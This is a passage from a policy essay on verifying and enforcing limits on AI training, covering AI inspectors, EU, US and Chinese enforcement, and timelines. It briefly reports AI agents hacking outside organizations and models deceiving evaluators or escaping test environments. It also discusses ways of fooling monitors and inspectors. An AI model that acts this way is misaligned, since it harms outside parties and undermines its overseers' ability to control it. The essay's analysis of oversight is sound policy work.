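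Roberts also gives a reason for caution. Some states find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Better evidence takes away their excuse but not their reluctance. The chance of a response therefore has two parts:

r = chance that states believe the finding × chance that they act if they believe it

Suppose states believe 50 percent of findings that a violation occurred, and act on 60 percent of the findings they believe. Then *r* is 30 percent, as in the first row of the earlier table. An inspector that convinced everyone would raise *r* to 60 percent, which is enough to deter cheating when the chance of detection is 90 percent and the gain equals the loss. If states act on only 40 percent of the findings they believe, the same inspector could raise *r* only to 40 percent, which is too low to deter cheating under those conditions.

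How many states act on a violation will depend on who feels threatened by it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did East Asian countries in the case of Iraq. A violation that gave China an advantage over the United States might seem just as remote to Brazil or Indonesia. They would have more reason to act if they believed the new model could escape human control and endanger them too. An AI inspector could support that belief if the parties let it report on a model's dangerous abilities, but such a report would reveal more than a verdict on whether the training run exceeded the cap.

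Shareable evidence would also help most with violations at declared sites. Evidence of a covert project would usually still come from spies, satellites and chip records, which are harder to publish. If a violation at a hidden site has a 40 percent chance of being detected and, once detected, a 30 percent chance of drawing a response, the chance of punishment is 12 percent. If those chances are 90 and 60 percent at a declared site, the chance of punishment there is 54 percent.

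Cheap inspection could even make states less likely to expect a response to violations. Chayes and Chayes note that American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without seriously trying to leave the treaties. An AI inspector might find hundreds of small breaches a year, and if governments ignored nearly all of them, a state planning a large violation might expect them to ignore that too.

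The parties could agree on a scale of responses in advance. A late declaration might lead to extra inspections, and an unapproved training run to an immediate shutdown of the chips involved. For the most serious violations, they could copy the trade rule that Downs and colleagues describe, under which retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes against it. The accused could then not block retaliation alone. A second check would still have to come before retaliation to guard against false alarms.

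AI inspectors make a scale of penalties more practical because they can apply the same test at every site and deliver the result within days, but they cannot make a powerful state accept the penalty. The United States and China would each have to agree beforehand to a response they could not block, and then allow it when their own laboratory was in breach.

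## Limits on companies within one country

Better verification leads more directly to enforcement within a country than between states. A company cannot veto the penalty for breaking its own country's law, and the regulator can use the courts and police, so a regulator that learns of a violation sooner can also act sooner. But the law must first set a limit. The main AI laws of late 2026 require developers to assess risks and disclose information, and none of those compared below caps or pauses training.

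### What an AI inspector could do for a regulator

Much of the verification design meant for rival states is unnecessary when a government regulates its own companies. The regulator can choose the AI model that does the checking, run it on its own machines and read its full reasoning. The regulator may learn company secrets, but tax and drug regulators already keep such secrets under confidentiality laws. A human auditor can also check the same files, so nobody has to rely on a one-word verdict from the model.

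Suppose a national law caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to register any run above 10²⁵. The company that owns the 50,000-chip site sends its job logs, power readings and network records to the regulator as they are created. An AI inspector adds up the compute behind each registered run and compares the total with the site's power use. It also reads the code of any job that appears to continue an earlier one. If it finds a discrepancy, it sends the files and its reasons to an auditor, who can question the engineers. The site reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in under six days, so the inspector could flag an unregistered run about 52 days before it passed the cap.

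The regulator would still need people. If the site runs 2,000 jobs a day and the inspector flags 0.5 percent of them, auditors have ten cases a day. If each auditor can clear two, the site needs five auditors, and 20 such sites need 100. The EU's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models along with much else, has around 125 staff in total, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

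Auditors will never discover what the inspector misses if they check only flagged jobs, so they could also check some unflagged jobs at random. If they checked 300 and found no violations, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged jobs broke the rules.

Some public bodies already use AI to help decide what their staff should examine. In 2023, the US Internal Revenue Service announced audits of 75 of the country's largest partnerships, which it had selected with the help of AI. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency collects news, research papers and social media posts in a database that predicts how relevant each item is to nuclear inspections, and analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model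 tries to provoke misbehavior in another and a third scores the results. Petri tests how a model behaves, not whether its developer has obeyed the law. None of these examples shows a regulator or laboratory using AI to judge compliance with an AI law, but the first two resemble the modest role described above.

### Europe's powers before a model is released

On paper, the EU has the strongest powers of any regulator considered here. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission may appoint independent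 experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A draft of the detailed procedures also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

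The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24 and says they were titled "Simple request for information". By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

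That investigation raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a narrower position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

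*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into three real companies' systems during a security test. The Commission's reading of the Act may be enough for incidents like this. It would not be enough for a cap or pause on training, which has to apply before a model is released, when the Commission's authority is most doubtful. A company could train an oversized model for internal research, store it securely, and probably remain outside the Act.

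### American audits and fines

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, these companies must follow a published safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the law's obligations generally, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks.

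According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer still chooses its auditor. It also writes the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own rules.

The Illinois law covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it, so it applies to unreleased models more clearly than the EU's does. But the audits are yearly, so the 90-day run in the earlier example could begin and end between two of them. An AI inspector that read the logs continuously would fill this gap, if the law gave it access.

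California's law on frontier developers requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. AB 1405, a bill introduced there in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could help keep out bad auditors, but it would not require developers to let any auditor in. Wilson Sonsini notes that whistleblowers in California can sue employers that retaliate against them, although only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

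Illinois's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are very small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion. If it had a 54 percent chance of being punished, as in the last section's best case, and punishment also took away whatever it gained, that fine would deter a violation worth up to about $1.8 billion. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation would deter one worth up to about $1.2 million, which a company could easily gain by releasing a model a few days earlier. The power to halt a run would matter more for a cap than either fine.

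### China's rules for public services

Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms only if it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. They can also suspend a service that breaks the rules. A laboratory that trained a model only for its own research would probably fall outside these rules, much as it would in Europe.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes closer to addressing the concerns behind a limit on development. It covers recursive self-improvement, models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. However, it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to continuing access. Zhao also points out that a company has limited ability to withdraw a model's weights once it has released them for anyone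 to download. A regulator that waits for the public release may therefore act too late.

### Promises without a penalty

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On September 29, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies would monitor their models during training and use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent committee of the board would make sure the company fixed any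 problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories promised in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. If they keep to this, auditors will start work at least a year before Illinois requires them. However, a company could dismiss an inconvenient auditor without breaking any law.

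Existing law might give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might be deceiving its customers. Even then, the FTC would be punishing the false claim rather than the breach of the accord, and a company could avoid the risk by not advertising its compliance.

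The government may also require some of what companies have promised. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His group is considering mandatory incident reports.

Dario Amodei has proposed embedding independent evaluators in companies during training, which would let outsiders see much more. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would admit such evaluators. An embedded evaluator could use an AI inspector to search the logs and could notice a dangerous run before it finished, which a yearly auditor might not. But the company would still decide whether to stop the run unless a law or contract provided otherwise.

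A company can easily change such a commitment, as Anthropic did. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures failed to keep up. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause unilaterally. No outsider could have made the company keep the pledge, though its removal doesn't prove that Anthropic would have broken it. A law that bound every company would also remove the pressure from domestic competitors not to slow down alone.

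| Arrangement | Who may look | Who decides | What sanction follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and experts it appoints | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model |
| Illinois law, with audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the company | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
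| California law | The state, through company reports | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | Regulators | Regulators | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | The company and its board | None in the accord |
| Embedded evaluators, as proposed | An independent evaluator inside the company | The company, unless a law or contract says otherwise | None yet |
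| Anthropic's former pause pledge | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | None |

### How domestic enforcement can fail

Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for information, expertise and often the models themselves. It took the EU months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following American export control orders. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it still needs developers to supply the models. AI inspectors could deepen this dependence, because the most capable ones would probably come from the same few companies. A regulator could use one company's model to inspect another company, although the two companies might be competitors or business partners. A model the regulator could download and run itself would be safer if it were good enough.

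A company could also move its training abroad. The EU can respond by barring the company from its market, regardless of where the training took place. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, it would lose $10 billion a year, far more than the maximum fine. But the Commission could not shut down a data center in Texas. The country that hosts the chips can shut the data center down, and it can refuse to license the chips for export, but researchers and copies of a model's weights are much easier to move than chips.

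Governments usually exempt some of their own work. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells to both the public and the armed forces might claim such an exemption for a suspicious run. Inspectors would need the right to check that claim, even if they could not examine the run itself.

Officials may also enforce the rules only when it suits them. A government could pursue a company that criticizes it and overlook violations by one that builds its weapons. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, so companies there already face state and federal governments that disagree. An AI inspector could apply the same test to every company, and publishing the results would make favoritism easier to see, though officials would still decide which cases to take to court.

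### Enforcement inside China

Some proposals for an AI treaty assume that each country will have an independent regulator with the power to shut down laboratories. Critics doubt that this would work in China. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders may want the laboratories to succeed. Local officials often benefit from the investment and prestige that an AI company brings, so they might warn it before an inspection or help it delay one.

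China's campaign against air pollution gives this criticism some support. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked air-quality monitors with cotton to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them. The monitors may have accurately measured the air that reached them. An AI inspector would have the same weakness if someone altered a laboratory's logs before it read them. China's central government responded to poor local enforcement partly by sending its own inspection teams. An AI inspector could similarly bypass local officials by sending records straight to Beijing, as long as the recording devices were hard to tamper with.

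China's leaders can act against a powerful company when they choose to. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. The critics have a better case when they question whether enforcement would be steady, since Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns that later fade. A regulator's independence from the Party may matter less than they suggest. International nuclear inspectors work at some Chinese civilian sites alongside authorities that lack this independence, and a competent regulator with outside inspectors checking its work might also be enough for AI.

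### How far domestic limits could reassure a rival

A foreign rival has to worry that companies will cheat against their government's wishes and that the government itself will order or tolerate cheating. Domestic enforcement reduces only the first risk and would not rule out a secret state project. Suppose the rival sees a 20 percent chance that the government would allow a violation and, if it would not, a 30 percent chance that a company would commit one anyway. The total chance of a violation is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent, and perfect enforcement would reduce it to 20 percent. If the rival instead put the chance of government cheating at 60 percent, perfect enforcement would reduce the total only from 72 to 60 percent.

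The rival would also need to believe the regulator's reports. Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and international inspectors check them against other evidence. Krawec examined how 24 of the inspectors' tools might apply to AI. She rates mandatory lists of a data center's hardware low on feasibility internationally, because no central body has the power to demand them. A national regulator could have that power, and could share the lists confidentially with a rival. She rates a public database of news, research and shipping information much higher, since nobody would need permission to build one. The rival could use it to look for companies or chips missing from the official lists.

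Public enforcement would give other countries further evidence that a government was applying the limits to its own companies. If the United States halted a leading laboratory's training run and the company fought the order in open court, China would see the American government making a real sacrifice. Staging such a case would be possible, but the deception would be hard to maintain because employees, investors and competitors would all have reasons to expose it. A regulator that reported perfect compliance every year would be less convincing, because a rival country could not tell whether companies were complying or inspectors were missing violations.

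The EU AI Act is a limited example of inspection across borders. European officials can demand information from American AI companies and evaluate their models because those companies want to sell in Europe. The companies accept this without a treaty or a trusted AI inspector. Even though the United States and the EU are allies, American export controls delayed the tests of Mythos. Chinese officials would probably meet much more resistance, and American AI companies have far less business in China to lose.

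## Whether inspection could be in place in time

European officials waited months to test Mythos while AI companies kept developing newer models. An AI inspector for a treaty would face longer delays. Engineers would have to build it and the equipment around it, a rival's experts would have to test both, governments would have to agree on terms, and technicians would have to fit devices to existing data centers.

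Forecasters disagree about how much time there is. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Plan A assumes 2030 if nobody intervenes. When the group behind Plan A finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's coauthors had median dates for human-level AI ranging from 2031 to 2035. These people worry about fast progress more than most, and many other forecasters expect these milestones to take longer.

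### Building the tools

The simplest method, counting chips by hand, could start almost as soon as governments let inspectors in, according to MIRI. More advanced tools would take longer, and Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they had examined still needed years of research and development.

One of the faster options was a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could record what was in the chip's memory and control which other chips it exchanged data with, and its case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, there is little public sign of a finished version. This doesn't disprove their estimate, which was for how long the work would take once someone started it.

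Plan A's estimates have the same ambiguity. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. But Friedman reports that, by the plan's own readiness assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. He says core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring, the integrity of reports and protection against side channels (such as changes in power use that could leak secrets) has not started or is not on track. Both accounts can be right, since the work could take one to two years from whenever it starts.

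The field developing these inspections was still tiny in 2026 and short of both talent and money. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley that year where about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits mostly agreed on a basic design. A data center's operator would declare its jobs, and the other side would check them using add-on devices and a computing cluster that could send out very little data. In an early test by Amodo, trying to provably wipe the memory of one rack of chips took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

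More money would probably help a great deal, because the field is so small that a few dozen good engineers would make a difference. But the estimate of one to two years is for equipment that shows what a data center is doing, and building an AI inspector whose verdict both governments accept is harder.

### Testing them to a rival's satisfaction

The nuclear test ban shows how long joint testing can take. In 1976, diplomats in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both sides of the Cold War worked out how countries could pool their records to detect underground explosions. The group began large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement. But he warns that two decades would be too long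 for AI, and that the group worked within arms-control institutions that already existed.

The group took so long partly because nobody needed its results before formal negotiations on the treaty began in January 1994. Testing verification methods went much faster when leaders wanted an answer. On May 31, 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure each other's nuclear explosions, and by mid-September each had done so at the other's test site. The measurements helped them settle the verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974, which entered into force in December 1990.

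The 1988 experiment compared ways of measuring the size of an explosion, which can't adapt to the test, but people trying to fool an AI inspector would learn from every failed attempt, so one successful trial would not be enough. Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Unofficial work also has a precedent. In May 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, and American scientists were taking measurements there by July.

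A similar project with China might struggle to find partners. The Berkeley workshop's participants concluded that China's treaty-oriented verification community was "essentially nonexistent". That may be changing, since several Chinese researchers co-wrote the November paper by Shih and colleagues.

### Negotiating and ratifying

Past arms-control agreements took anywhere from less than two years to several decades.

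| Agreement | First formal talks to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 6 years, with a long break | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nearly 13 years | 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 2 years and 8 months | Still not in force after 30 years |
| New START | 11 months | 10 months |

New START was quick because American and Russian negotiators could adapt a treaty from 1991, and their inspectors already knew each other's procedures. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. An AI agreement would have no earlier treaty to adapt, but its drafters could avoid giving so many countries a veto.

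Governments could save time by making a political agreement that needs no US Senate vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect without one, and the next US president abandoned it less than three years after sanctions were lifted. Governments may therefore also be able to leave such an agreement more quickly.

Talks on AI between Washington and Beijing have moved slowly. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the two presidents' May 2026 summit, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement. Six months later, the channel for reporting AI incidents still wasn't working. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected Beijing not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with pressure through export controls.

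A review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, is more hopeful, arguing that the case against a deal is not obviously stronger than the case against limiting nuclear weapons was in the late 1940s. But it also calls how long it actually took to get a nuclear deal "grounds for concern".

### Installing them in existing data centers

Some of the equipment would be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices recording traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, and taps on the much faster links inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $2 billion site, that is less than $200,000 for the external taps and $4 million to $30 million for the internal ones. The underlying technology is already on sale, but Cankaya expects operators to install the internal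 taps in phases and check random samples of the traffic.

Skilled labor may be scarcer than hardware. If 1,000 declared sites need taps and a joint team of American and Chinese specialists takes three weeks at each, 50 teams would finish in 60 weeks, but ten would need almost six years. All the participants in the Berkeley workshop together could have staffed only a handful of such teams.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, governments start with a rule that is easy to check. Hamamoto describes how, in 2029, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and the two countries send inspectors to each other's sites. Within a year, the count includes every company with more than about 2,800. All new training runs stop while technicians install devices that can confirm the chips are only running existing models. Inspection would begin quickly, but the two governments would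 have to accept one of the most drastic limits before better verification tools were ready. Friedman thinks it is unrealistic to go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, as the scenario does.

### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

The total delay depends on how much of the work can happen at the same time. If governments negotiate while engineers build and test, then

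time until inspection works = the longer of (building + testing) and (negotiating + ratifying), plus installing

If building takes two years, testing one, negotiating and ratifying two, and installing one, the work would take six years in sequence or four with overlap. Starting in January 2027, the faster schedule would finish at the end of 2030, two years after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research and around the date that Plan A assumes. That would be early enough if the forecasts of 2031 to 2035 are right. Nobody has tried any of this for AI, so each of these durations could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

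AI systems could change a great deal over such a period. METR's January 2026 estimates imply that the length of task AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a stricter standard of success, the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Over two years, tasks would become about 290 times longer at the 89-day rate, 52 times longer at the 4.2-month rate and 11 times longer at the seven-month rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests, so it is hard to know which rate still holds.

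### A threshold that ages

A compute cap can go out of date while governments are still preparing to enforce it. If algorithms need *a* times fewer operations each year to produce the same capability, then after *t* years

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today / *a*ᵗ

Suppose negotiators choose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP because that is what a dangerous capability requires today. If efficiency triples each year, the same capability needs only 10²⁶ / 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. A developer could then build the system the cap was meant to prevent with less than 4 percent of the permitted compute, and an inspector that started work that year could correctly report that everyone was complying.

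The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table shows what this range would mean after three years for the 50,000-chip site in the earlier example, which takes 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

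| Rate of progress | FLOP needed after three years | Time at the 50,000-chip site | Chips needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 8,400 |
| Falls to a third every year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 1,900 |
| Halves every 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | 9 hours | 340 |

The treaty could lower the cap automatically, for example to a third of its previous level each year. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every five months, the cap would be more than five times too high after three years. If it halved only every 14 months, the cap would by then be almost five times stricter than necessary, and companies would complain that it was stopping harmless work. A technical body could instead adjust the cap each year using new evidence, but laboratories would have to share how fast their algorithms were improving, which they usually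 keep secret.

Lower caps also bring smaller sites into the inspection system. Astral Codex Ten warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, deals between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. If efficiency triples each year, the number of chips needed for the 58-day run falls from 50,000 to 100 in less than six years, even if the chips don't improve.

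### Whether AI can shorten the delays

Supporters of AI inspectors reply that AI will speed up the verification work too. This is persuasive for coding and for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to defeat a system. AI agents could write monitoring software, generate thousands of fake laboratories with hidden violations, and keep trying new ways to hide them. They could also work on problems with a clear measure of success, such as reducing the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because people can check a proposed solution without trusting the AI that found it.

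Suppose 18 of the 24 months of building and 6 of the 12 months of testing consist of such work, and AI does it ten times faster. Building and testing together would then take a little over 14 months instead of 36. But negotiating and ratifying would still take 24 months, so the full schedule would shrink only from four years to three, and speeding up the engineering further would not shorten it any more.

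AI could help negotiators draft text and compare proposals, but it can't hold a Senate vote or give Chinese officials experience of working with American inspectors. Kokotajlo similarly expects AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people to speed up social change by much less than a hundredfold, because people would still think at their usual pace. People would also limit the speed of testing, because if an American AI system reported that an American inspector had no hidden flaws, China would want its own experts to check.

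Factories also have to make the devices, and electricians and network engineers have to install them at each site, at least until robots can do it. This takes time, but governments could shorten the delay by installing some equipment before there is an agreement, which would cost little for the taps on outside connections.

### The best inspectors arrive too late

A more capable AI will make a better inspector, but by the time it exists, the systems that the agreement was supposed to limit will too. If the limit is a ban on automated AI research, an AI able to follow everything an automated laboratory does may be able to run such a laboratory itself. The company that built the AI could then use it for the forbidden work while a rival was still testing it as an inspector.

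The laboratories' models also keep improving during the testing period. If their task lengths double every 4.2 months and a rival takes a year to test an inspector, the newest models will handle tasks about seven times as long as the inspector could when testing began. With a three-month test, the tasks will be only about 1.6 times as long. Faster testing narrows the gap but gives the rival less time to find hidden flaws.

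An older AI model can still be useful for inspection, because a cheat has to keep its records consistent, and the model can detect that two files disagree without being able to devise the deception. The gap between inspection models and the newest models also stops growing if the limit slows the newest ones. MIRI makes this point about capability tests, which might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier progress. The gap is therefore most dangerous before the limit takes effect, when simple methods such as switching off chips would be most valuable.

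Political will may arrive late for a similar reason. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project says that a deal may become more viable later, because AI will have larger effects on the world and governments will be more willing to take drastic action, but warns that this might be too late and that starting early is very important. A government that waits until the danger is obvious would need to have funded inspection tools before then.

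### What could start within one or two years

Governments can take smaller steps before an AI inspector is finished. The table compares what each step could plausibly achieve by the end of 2028, assuming work starts in early 2027.

| Step | What it could deliver | What it would not settle | Needs both governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic testbeds and prizes | Working prototypes with measured failure rates | Whether a rival trusts them | No |
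| Human inspectors who count chips | A shared register of large data centers | What the chips compute | Yes |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Earlier warning, and practice in resolving disputes | Whether anyone slows down | Yes |
| Joint US–Chinese trials | Error rates for a few tools that both sides accept | Whether either side accepts a limit | Yes, or scientists from both |
| Checks that some chips only run existing models | Evidence that those chips are not training | Training on other chips | No, for a domestic rule |

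**Domestic testbeds** are the easiest place to start. Besides the consortium and verifiable data center mentioned earlier, Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends shared hardware testbeds, prize competitions, and research programs at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. None of these requires China's consent, and a prototype that survives determined attacks would give negotiators something specific to discuss.

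Human inspectors could start soonest after an agreement, but political permission for them would be the hardest to get. Letting them count chips at large civilian sites would be more acceptable than giving them access to code.

**Advance notice** is a smaller concession for governments than a cap, and they have agreed to something similar before. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their nuclear experiment in May 1988, they also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, effective immediately. A notice requirement for AI can also start well below the level that worries governments, since announcing a harmless run is little burden. If the dangerous level is 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency triples each year, a notice threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover runs that reach the same capability for about two years.

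Joint trials could begin with one small tool. For example, American and Chinese engineers could each build a network tap, exchange them, and spend three months trying to make the other side's device record false data. This would be much less than a treaty, but each government would learn which attacks the other knew how to stop. That knowledge could be sensitive, so the two might prefer to start with university scientists and ordinary hardware. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favors "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. If even a joint trial proved too ambitious, the two countries could run separate tests and compare some of the results.

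**Checks on chips that run existing models** may be ready before checks on training. A commenter under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with these and auditing finished models until training is easier to verify. Such checks could support a domestic rule, which Rodriguez and Cox list among Kokotajlo's proposals, that might require a company to use 80 percent of its compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. A company using 60 percent for research would have to cut that by two-thirds. The rule would slow research without banning it, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the rule, as they would a cap.

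Companies could also start recording network traffic before anyone decides who may read the records. A domestic law could require taps on the largest sites and keep the hashes inside the country. If the United States and China reached an agreement in 2030, each could give the other its hashes from 2027 onward and let inspectors check selected jobs against the original files. Without those hashes, inspectors would have no independent record of what the sites had trained since 2027.
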